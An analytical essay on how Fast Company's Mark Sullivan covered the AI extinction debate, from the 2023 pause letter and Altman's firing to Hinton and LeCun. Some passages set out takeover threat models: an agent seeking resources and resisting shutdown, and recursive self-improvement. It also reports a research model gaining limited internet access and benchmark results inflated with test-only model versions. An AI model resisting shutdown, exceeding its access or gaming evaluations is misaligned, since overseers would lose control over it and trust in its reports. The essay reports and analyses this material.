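# Mark Sullivan's Fast Company reporting on the AI extinction debate

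## Mark Sullivan and the AI warnings of 2023

Mark Sullivan is a senior writer at Fast Company, an American business magazine, where he covers emerging technology, artificial intelligence (AI) and technology policy. He joined in January 2016 from the technology news site VentureBeat. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, reported that he had covered Apple and health technology at VentureBeat for 21 months, after nearly seven years as a senior editor at PCWorld and TechHive, and that he would start at Fast Company by covering the big consumer hardware and software companies. His short VentureBeat biography, *Mark Sullivan*, also lists Light Reading, CNET and Wired. He therefore came to AI as a reporter on products and the companies that sell them. He writes the magazine's AI newsletter, AI Decoded, which went out weekly on LinkedIn when Fast Company published *The return of Sam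 Altman to OpenAI* in November 2023. LeadingAge Ohio's *Five AI Newsletters to Make You Sound Smart Quickly* (2025) still named him as its writer.

That beat includes the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Researchers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Sullivan's articles can show whether he treats the claim, and the people who make it, with sympathy, skepticism or neutrality. The subject is probably a small part of his work. The aggregator QOSHE's page *Mark Sullivan* lists 50 of his Fast Company headlines from November 2025 to March 2026. Most are about products, chipmakers, company strategy and Washington, and none contains the words "extinction", "existential" or "doomer". Because editors often write headlines, the list shows what he covers but is poor evidence of his opinions.

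People who fear an AI catastrophe have two different dangers in mind. One is misuse, in which people use AI for destructive ends, such as designing a weapon. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Fortune (2024) reported that three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, named both dangers in an open letter with a dozen other scientists. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes one feared route to losing control, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build stronger versions of itself faster than people can understand them. If its goals differ from theirs, they may have little chance to contain it. Insiders express their guesses at the odds of disaster as a single number, "p(doom)", which Axios notes has no scientific basis. The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters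 when reading a journalist, because someone can worry a lot about the first and have no view on the second.

### The pause letter

The first big public warning of 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, urged all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance.

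The signatories wanted developers to make existing systems more accurate, more reliable and easier to interpret, rather than stop all AI work. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

To justify a pause, the signers asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk losing control of civilization. They also objected that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand or reliably control. The letter does not use the word "extinction", and a reader could support a pause because of propaganda and lost jobs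 alone.

The institute published the letter on March 29. Mathews (2023) reported in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* that it had more than 1,200 signatures on March 30. By May 5, the institute had 27,565. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and a few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

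The signatories did not all fear the same thing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, signed. More than three years later, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed a former lab employee's warning on television that the human species might be gone in five years. He argues that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. Nor did every signatory expect a pause. Musk said in June 2023 that he had not thought anyone would agree to one, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. For at least some signatories, the letter seems to have been a way to start an argument.

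Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. The letter's first footnote, which supports its claim that AI poses "profound risks", begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days in a joint statement. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and result from the actions of the companies that deploy it, and that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the machines can do. The criticism is not entirely fair, since the first risks the letter lists are propaganda and job losses, but its text does not mention biased output or the low-paid workers who label training data.

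Sullivan covered the letter the week it appeared, in Fast Company's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?* He wrote in his own voice that its concerns, "in general, are valid", and he treated the sentence about an out-of-control race as the core of its argument. He supported this judgment mostly with concerns about products already on the market. Companies were racing to release chatbots and image generators, nobody could fully explain the systems' output, and it was hard to detect when the systems injected harmful biases from their training data. Sullivan added the point about bias himself. He gave half a sentence to the fear that AI might "replace us", after misinformation and jobs, and neither endorsed nor disputed it.

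Sullivan doubted that the moratorium would work because, he wrote, the technology was already out. OpenAI was selling software developers access to GPT-4, plugins were connecting ChatGPT to companies' own data, and much of the research was in open-source models that anyone could copy. Sullivan thought the danger might lie in the apps and plugins, and he quoted a tweet by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who called the moratorium counterproductive because it did nothing about them.

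Part of this criticism is mistaken. The signatories wanted labs to stop training stronger models, but Sullivan opened by saying they wanted companies to stop releasing new ones (further down he correctly described a moratorium on development). Labs could still hold off on training GPT-4's successor even though GPT-4 was already on sale. He also thought that the biggest problem, "perhaps", was reliance on the U.S. government, whose legislators mostly knew little about the technology. The signatories had asked the labs to act first, with governments only as a fallback. In practice, though, Sullivan was right to focus on government, since fierce competitors were never likely to halt voluntarily and a pause would have depended on government action.

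Bengio is the only signatory who argues the case for action in the article. Asked, in effect, whether it was too late, he compared AI to climate change, where acting late is better than not acting, and to nuclear weapons, where rival countries all gain from treaties. Sullivan contrasted this with the view of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had told Fast Company that releasing a model publicly lets people find and fix its faults. Schmidt did worry about models released out of public view and without restrictions. Sullivan also reported that several unnamed experts on Twitter expected rich AI companies to be the real beneficiaries of the letter. He followed this with an unrelated objection from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who compared the pause in a tweet to a Catholic ban on the printing press.

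### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose was to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. The warning made no demand comparable to a six-month pause.

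Perhaps for that reason, some people who had not signed the earlier letter signed this one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated May 30, names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio as signatories. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The AI news site The Decoder pointed out that LeCun and Meta as a company were missing, as was Marcus at launch.

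A commentator in Fortune (2023) speculated that the lab leaders supported the statement because it advertised the power of their technology and committed them to nothing. The commentator also objected that the statement, like the pause letter, drew attention toward possible long-term dangers and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. The critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* gave a longer list of neglected harms, which included exploited labor, stolen data and the industry's use of resources. Lennard (2026) made the same objection in September 2026 in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and included data centers and AI weapons among the harms.

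The strength of the objection depends on whether public concern is fixed, so that worrying about extinction leaves less concern for bias. It might be, but concern about one danger could also make people more willing to regulate the other. Even if warnings about extinction do draw attention away from bias, that doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is. The Fortune commentator, a skeptic, conceded that the risk of extinction might exist.

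A handful of searches turned up no article by Sullivan on the extinction statement.

The labs did not pause in 2023. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. In October 2025 the institute made a stronger demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Gadget Review's *AI Godfathers Lead Global Revolt to Pause Superintelligence Before Humanity Loses Control* reported that more than 800 public figures supported the call, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

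Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the U.S. government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI then briefly halted some of its training in August and again from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said the second halt came after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

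### Doomers, effective altruists and accelerationists

Journalists often sort the people in this dispute into camps with names that are not neutral. "Doomer" is an often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members work on AI risk and others on poverty or animal welfare, so an effective altruist does not necessarily fear AI.

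Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. It began online, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its introduction to a May 2022 tweet by a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for this outlook in October 2023. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is critical of the movement, describes adherents as believing that the possible benefits far outweigh the risks, and as dismissing people who raise those risks as "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

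Conflict between the camps became a common explanation for events at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* described how the media presented the affair as a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI development and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up.

Many of the people in the events of 2023 fit neither camp, and a reporter who uses only those two will misplace them. Altman signed a warning about extinction and kept building the technology. Marcus wanted a pause but thinks the end-of-the-world scenarios are absurd. Bender and Gebru object both to the industry and to the people who warn that its products may take over.

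### Judging how Sullivan frames the dispute

Framing is how an article presents a dispute through its labels, its order, the people it quotes, and what the writer asserts. Sullivan's own assertions, made in the first person or without attribution, are the most telling evidence, because quoting someone shows only that he thought they were worth hearing.

A reporter can call the same person a "doomer" or an "AI pioneer". In his article on the pause letter, Sullivan treated the two sides evenly, calling both Bengio, who signed it, and LeCun, who mocked it, an "AI pioneer". He used neither "doomer" nor "extinction" in the article.

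Who gets the last word also matters, but less, because a reporter may simply end on the practical question of what to do next. The Fast Company article ends with three paragraphs on the views of Hemant Taneja, chief executive of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. Taneja doubted that a six-month pause would reduce the risks as its backers hoped, and he wanted rules that would not slow innovation. Sullivan did not tell readers what General Catalyst does, though that information would have been useful to them.

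Finally, it matters whether anyone answers the objections, and who does. Bengio had a chance to answer the claim that it was too late to act. No signatory replied to Schmidt, LeCun or Taneja, and Sullivan did not press any of the three on what should happen if a lab trains a system it cannot control. Sullivan treats the signatories' worries more sympathetically than their proposal, so his coverage of the danger and of the remedy needs to be judged separately in his later work too.

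## Caution against speed in the firing and return of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity. By Monday the board had installed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief, and Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman their own research division. More than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless the two came back, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) adds that neither man got his board seat back and that the new directors agreed to investigate the firing.

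Sullivan's newsletter *The return of Sam Altman to OpenAI*, sent just after the deal, suggested that the board might have had good reason to fire Altman. Its headline in Fast Company calls it "a contrarian's take". Platformer observed that the board's silence had made Altman the hero of the story.

### A contest between two founders

Sullivan conceded that nobody had clearly explained the firing. Drawing on published reports and his own unnamed sources, he suggested that it was the flashpoint of an "ideological competition" between Altman and Ilya Sutskever over how to run an AI company. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, was one of the directors who removed Altman.

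Sullivan described Sutskever as "something like OpenAI's spiritual leader", a scientist with several landmark discoveries. Colleagues spoke of him reverently, and his oil painting of the company's logo hung over the first floor of its headquarters. Sullivan thought Sutskever was not very interested in capitalism and called him a follower of effective altruism, which Sullivan took to mean sharing the benefits of OpenAI's technology widely and not performing for investors every quarter. He wrote that Sutskever's version also meant slower research, slower product launches and rigorous safety work at every stage.

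Sullivan portrayed Altman as largely a product of Silicon Valley, a former head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator who acknowledges the risks of AI but is less hesitant to release it. At DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference in early November, Altman "skillfully" presided over a lineup of new products. He and Brockman then spoke to reporters, but Sutskever was not seen there. Sullivan thought the event might have triggered the firing, and Platformer gives the idea some support. OpenAI announced custom chatbots at the conference, a first step toward AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and their release reportedly infuriated Sutskever.

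Sullivan writes respectfully about both Sutskever and Altman, but his word choice favors Sutskever, presenting his side as principled and Altman's as mostly interested in money. He describes Sutskever's approach as "slow-and-safe" and says it puts morals over profits. He calls Altman's approach "product- and profit-centric", says Altman's investors were "howling" for his return, and notes that the employees who signed the letter demanding it had a financial stake in the company. Sullivan quotes nobody who thought the board was wrong about Altman. His one outside source, the software executive Tristan Louis, blamed OpenAI's convoluted structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a business.

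Sullivan wrote that Sutskever's bid for a more cautious OpenAI might have "simply been defeated", but he didn't mention that Sutskever had by then changed sides. On Monday, before the deal, Sutskever apologized for his role and said he wanted Altman back. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece hostile to the board, reported that he had also signed the employees' letter.

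### Why the board may have been right

Sullivan conceded that the board might have handled the firing poorly, but he urged readers to consider that its intentions might have been "good, and correct", mainly because OpenAI's product "could be catastrophically dangerous in the hands of the wrong people". He argued that the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things" suits AI about as badly as it would suit nuclear weapons, so developers must take the time to study harmful uses. He saw a strong argument for building safeguards alongside any product, such as triggers that detect and shut down destructive applications.

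Sullivan's nuclear comparison is the most alarming thing he wrote about AI that year, at least among the articles considered here. It works as an objection to the motto, since breaking things is only tolerable when someone can repair them. But it is weak evidence about OpenAI's products, because ChatGPT had been public for a year and Sullivan named no catastrophe that its users could then have caused. He also proposed only a modest remedy, which was for safeguards to keep pace with products. That is much less than the moratorium he had doubted in March, and a company can do it without waiting for its rivals or for Congress.

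He then suggested that OpenAI might have made more progress than it had admitted toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks. He had raised this possibility in an article that Monday, and he thought it might put the affair in a "scarier" light. The newsletter includes no evidence of such progress.

*OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) soon relayed a Reuters report that seemed to fit the idea. According to the report, several researchers had written to the board about Q*, a project that could solve grade-school mathematics and that they feared could threaten humanity. But CJR noted that other sources soon doubted that Q* was a great leap or had anything to do with the firing. Sullivan had only called the idea possible, and anyone outside the company could say little more.

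When Sullivan describes a catastrophe in his own voice, he mainly describes misuse, in which the wrong people get hold of the product or someone finds a destructive use for it. Even nuclear weapons are dangerous chiefly because people might use them. A trigger that shuts down a malicious customer would do little about a system that resists its own developers.

Loss of control is closer to the worry Sullivan reports from Sutskever, who had said that AI could seriously threaten humanity someday if people did not manage it carefully now. In *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, Mollman (2023) describes this as a fear of superintelligence "going rogue". The passage on general AI could refer to either danger, because Sullivan never explains what would make general AI scarier.

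### Effective altruism on the board

Sullivan's account of effective altruism is the weakest part of the newsletter. He associates the movement with sharing the benefits of AI widely, which is closer to OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity than to the movement's aim of doing the most good. Gizmodo also defined effective altruism loosely, as a plan for well-meaning people to get extremely rich and give the money away. Platformer was more careful, explaining that effective altruist groups look for causes that other donors neglect and were early funders of research into the long-term consequences of AI.

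Sullivan also seems to have attached the effective altruist label to the wrong director, Sutskever. Platformer reported that two directors Sullivan doesn't mention, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the movement. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, also listed those two, and not Sutskever, as the directors with ties to it.

OpenAI denied any connection. A spokesperson had told VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists". The Daily Beast called this claim debunked, because McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Toner had spoken at the movement's conferences and worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The denial might be defensible for Toner, since a person can work with a movement without joining it, but it is much harder to defend for McCauley, who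 helped govern one of the movement's main organizations.

Sutskever's later testimony makes him an unlikely leader of an effective altruist faction. He was deposed on October 1, 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and knew only vaguely about Toner's tie to Open Philanthropy, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He remembered a paper Toner published in October 2023 as praising Anthropic, a rival lab. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. When the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, he was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the others were much more supportive. His testimony doesn't show that he was unworried about AI, since people can fear superintelligence without belonging to the movement.

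### The board's reasons

OpenAI's leaders gave conflicting explanations from the start, which Platformer collected. Sutskever told staff that the firing was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which some employees took as a complaint about speed. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then ruled out safety as a cause and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". Sullivan left out both denials and the board's original complaint about Altman's candor, all of which his readers would have needed to judge his theory.

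Later evidence points mostly to distrust. Toner eventually said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about safety processes, and that he had lied to other directors to push her out after her paper appeared. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, reads this as a complaint primarily about trust, not safety. An insider told The Independent that directors feared Altman was making it impossible for them to supervise the company.

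Sutskever's deposition supports that reading. He thought the independent directors should fire Altman, and had sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. DevDay therefore probably wasn't the trigger, though it may have hardened his view.

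Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check several of her accounts with the people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" and pointed to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed the memo and said he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest. The jury rejected Musk's suit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit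 origins, so the verdict does not settle why the board acted.

Trust and safety were linked at OpenAI. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode. A board cannot oversee safety if it cannot rely on what its chief executive says about safety reviews. Sutskever also made this connection at the trial, calling Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI" (Republic World, *OpenAI Showdown*).

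This evidence supports Sullivan's conclusion more than his explanation. The directors do seem to have had serious reasons, some of them about safety. But the dispute was not simply between a scientist who wanted to go slowly and a salesman who wanted to go fast. Slashdot, summarizing a May 2025 article, reported that Sutskever thought Altman's behavior was slowing research as well as undermining safety decisions. Someone who mainly wanted slower research would probably not have complained about the delay.

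Sullivan had asked whether anything would change at OpenAI. Six months later, Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reported that Toner and McCauley thought developments since they left were a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. They cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. The new board replied that it agreed AI needs effective regulation.

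### The case for speed

Supporters of faster development saw the week differently. Marc Andreessen, who had published the accelerationist manifesto a month earlier, posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday after the firing. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reported that Andreessen also shared a thread telling "doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot on a ridiculous stunt. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos replied to the thread, claiming that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate the company and advising founders to choose boards friendly to e/acc. The investor David Sacks wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace the directors.

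Accelerationists back their taunts with a moral argument. They believe that AI will bring rapid scientific progress and save lives, so people owe it to future generations to speed it up. In Prospect's summary of Andreessen's manifesto, anyone who slows AI down has the blood of those generations on their hands. The argument has some force, because if AI leads to a cure for a disease, people will die each year the cure is delayed. But it assumes that going faster doesn't much increase the chance of a disaster, which Sutskever and others doubted.

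Sullivan mentions none of this, and his newsletter never names effective accelerationism. He explains the other side through Altman's background and the financial interests of investors and employees. A non-exhaustive search found no Sullivan articles that name the movement.

Money was certainly involved. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece for The Information, Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and argued that misplaced concern about existential risk was holding back human potential. His firm had invested in OpenAI, but that does not refute his argument. It is also unclear whether employees signed the letter for the money. A source told The Free Press that almost all of the 770 signatories had an e/acc mindset, but one source is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Platformer gave a simpler reason, that Altman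 was a popular leader.

Other outlets used the labels Sullivan avoided. Lichtenberg described the affair as a conflict between accelerationists and "doomers". The Daily Beast blamed a "tiny group of doomsayers" for hijacking the company. Prospect also called the directors doomers, but it criticized both camps and called for more attention to the biases in systems already in use. By contrast, the Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called Altman's return "a resounding victory" for effective accelerationists and for the very rich.

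Sullivan's reporting is closest to Scientific American's, since both describe financial power overcoming a nonprofit's mission, but his tone is calmer and he leaves room for doubt. He avoids the word "doomer," which lets readers take Sutskever's caution seriously. He also leaves out e/acc, so he doesn't have to answer people who favored speed on principle.

### Altman's "Reflections"

Sullivan returned to the firing in January 2025, after Altman published a blog post called "Reflections" about OpenAI's first nine years. Sullivan wrote in Fast Company's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed* that the board had cited problems of trust and concerns about Altman's handling of safety measures. He identified Toner as an AI safety expert and reported her complaints about ChatGPT's launch and the inaccurate safety information. He no longer described a contest of ideologies or mentioned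 effective altruism. This version is much closer to what witnesses later said under oath.

Sullivan gave Altman's side more space than he had in 2023. Altman attributed the turmoil partly to the strain of building a company at speed, and called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". Sullivan noted that Altman took responsibility, but thought he was also implying that the old board lacked the perspective to govern such a company. Sullivan remained skeptical of how Altman got his job back. Altman credited two friends, the investor Ron Conway and the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky, with saving OpenAI. Sullivan suspected that they had helped rally employees and investors against the board, and again pointed out that both groups had a financial interest.

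Sullivan also continued to portray Altman as an entrepreneur. He found it interesting that Altman mentioned growth and financial reward first among ChatGPT's effects, and he reminded readers that Altman is not an AI researcher. But he also explained that OpenAI needs new products and growth to pay for its research, since training and running advanced models costs billions.

Sullivan gave OpenAI "a very good chance" of being first to AGI, and he read Altman as suggesting that the company already had systems that fit the term or soon would. But he cautioned that OpenAI had changed its definition of AGI in 2018, from a system with the learning and reasoning powers of a human mind to the wording now in its charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might meet the second definition without reasoning or learning as a person does. Sullivan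 gives readers a reason to ask what Altman means when he says that AGI is close, though he doesn't accuse OpenAI of making its goal easier to reach.

Sullivan first reported the hopes for superintelligence. Such systems might solve problems that people cannot, such as curing cancer, and Altman expected them to speed up science and increase prosperity. Sullivan then ended the article by saying, in his own voice, that superintelligence would begin an era "in which humans are no longer the smartest entities in our environment". The danger here seems to come from the machines rather than from people with bad intentions, as it did when he wrote in his own voice in 2023. He does not say what the machines might do or how likely it is.

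## Hinton, LeCun and how near the danger is

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about whether machines will become smarter than people soon, and about how worried people should be if they do. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that made today's chatbots possible. Hinton signed the 2023 extinction statement, but LeCun did not. Sullivan has written repeatedly about LeCun, but a search found no article by him about Hinton.

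### Hinton's argument

Hinton worked at Google for ten years and retired in 2023 to be free of corporate constraints. According to Fortune (2024), when he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year, he told NPR that AI systems "could get more intelligent than us and could decide to take over", and that people need to worry now about how to prevent it. His view had not softened by June 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that he thought these beings would soon be much smarter than people.

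The fear applies even to machines without malice. AI companies are building agents that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent may try to get them. It may also resist shutdown, unless its developers have managed to give it aims that rule this out. People normally deal with a faulty machine by noticing the fault and turning it off, and both become harder if the machine can predict its overseers better than they can predict it. People have never had to control something smarter than themselves, and if the first serious failure might be permanent, they need a solution before they build the system.

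The step about aims is the easiest to challenge. Developers choose what to train a system to do, and they might succeed in training it to accept correction. Hinton claimed in 2024 that AI *could* take over, which is a good reason to work on prevention but not much evidence of how likely a takeover is. The urgency of that work depends mainly on how soon machines will be smart enough to be a threat, and LeCun thinks the AI industry is taking the wrong approach to making them that smart.

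### LeCun's argument

LeCun argues that a system needs a "world model" to plan. This model predicts what the world will be like after a given action, so the system can compare several actions before it takes one. A toddler who has played with cups knows what will happen to a cup pushed off a table. A large language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and LeCun doubts that text contains enough about the physical world to teach it such things.

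In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" and said that AI would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data. In June he told the VivaTech technology conference that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

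If LeCun is right, a language model could not take over, because it would have to anticipate how people will respond and adjust its plans. In a 2023 profile, Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*, he dismissed the risk that AI will destroy humanity as "preposterous". He also expects AI to become safer as it becomes more capable, and compared it to a car that goes faster but has brakes, seatbelts and airbags. The comparison is limited because engineers made cars safer by studying many crashes, and Hinton is worried about a failure that people might not get the chance to study.

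LeCun's own worry is that a few companies will control the technology. He expects AI assistants to supply most of what people read and hear, and every model has biases, as every newspaper does. He therefore wants developers to release models openly so that many different assistants can exist. At VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal, and criticized the arrogance of thinking that only a few people are fit to control AI. His argument against leaving safety to the biggest labs is serious, but it doesn't show that open models are safe.

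Some of LeCun's claims about what language models cannot do have proved more accurate than others. In the 2023 profile, he argued that they did not understand the world, could not plan, and could not do simple things that a 10-year-old would learn in minutes. The claim about planning now looks wrong. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, which they could hardly do without breaking the job into steps, checking the results and changing course. LeCun conceded in June that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding.

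LeCun has also made the claim more carefully. In early 2024 he told TIME that language models can't plan anything "other than things they've been trained on". This version is harder to refute, since it is often unclear whether a plan is new or a variation on something in the training data. It is also less comforting, because people have written down many ways to break into computers and deceive one another, and a machine that could only adapt those might still do a lot of damage. Skill at coding is little evidence that a model understands physical objects, so it doesn't count against that part of his argument.

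### Sullivan's articles on LeCun

QOSHE's index of Sullivan's headlines lists four about LeCun and none about Hinton. That may not mean much, because LeCun was in the news at the time for leaving Meta to start a company. None of the four articles is about extinction.

Sullivan's November article for Fast Company, *What AI pioneer Yann LeCun will likely build after departing Meta*, is business news with some technical background. Sullivan explained that Meta would keep adding data and computing power to the transformer, the design behind most language models. LeCun doubted that this approach had produced AI that truly reasons rather than just detects patterns.

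Fast Company's January 2026 article *Yann LeCun* is about whether Meta tested its models honestly. LeCun had told the Financial Times that researchers "fudged a little bit" by using different versions of the Llama 4 model on different tests to improve the results. Outside testers had already suspected that the tested models were not the ones Meta released. Sullivan included a denial from Meta vice president Ahmad Al-Dahle, who blamed differences in how cloud services ran the models.

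Sullivan came closest to taking LeCun's side in December, when he called the pursuit of AGI "Big AI's biggest sales pitch" in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025). He wrote that companies had used it to win investment, fascinate the technology press and charm policymakers. Eleven months earlier he had given OpenAI a very good chance of reaching AGI first. He now reported LeCun's argument that general intelligence is an illusion even in humans. LeCun argued that computers beat people at chess, some animals outperform people at other tasks, and people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems beyond them.

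Sullivan wrote that LeCun's critics, whom he did not name, argue that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially when compared with a calculator. He then wrote "I don't know who's right" and turned to what he saw as LeCun's broader point, that labs should build AI for specific, useful purposes.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. LeCun has shown that nobody is good at everything, but most people don't take general intelligence to mean being good at everything. His point also has little bearing on danger, because a machine that was hopeless at many tasks could still be very hard to stop if it was better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning.

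By March 2026 LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), had raised $1.03 billion. In Fast Company's *Investors bet $1 billion on AI pioneer Yann LeCun’s vision* (2026), Sullivan mentioned critics in only one sentence, where he wrote that plenty of AI commentators on X disagreed with LeCun. He named two researchers who also work on world models, Fei-Fei Li and Pieter Abbeel, and said LeCun was "in good company". He described LeCun as "something like royalty in AI circles" and expected AMI to attract the people it needed.

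The next item in the same newsletter is in tension with this one. In it, Sullivan wrote that generative models are still improving and that the pace seems to be increasing. His example was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which many users found better at organizing projects and coordinating agents, though some critics wanted a bigger leap in intelligence. If the models LeCun considers a dead end are getting better at this kind of work, readers would want to know what he thinks of that, but Sullivan did not connect the two stories.

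Sullivan also quoted AMI's promise to build AI that can "reason and plan" and is "controllable and safe", but he did not ask how the company would keep it under control. The missing answer is the biggest gap in LeCun's case against fearing extinction, because his reassurance is about language models and he is raising money to build the abilities he says they lack. If AMI succeeds, LeCun will lose his main reason for thinking a takeover is impossible and will face the problem that worries Hinton.

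A breakthrough in world models could spread as quickly as deep learning did. In a conversation with Manyika published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, LeCun recalls his surprise that people adopted deep learning within eighteen months of the early papers. LeCun's argument is a reason to think the danger is further off than Hinton believes, but not to call it preposterous.

Fast Company covered LeCun's views on extinction in the 2023 profile, whose headline refers to "the AI doomer narrative". The copy on Fast Company Middle East names no author, so the profile is evidence of how the magazine covered the subject, not of how Sullivan framed it.

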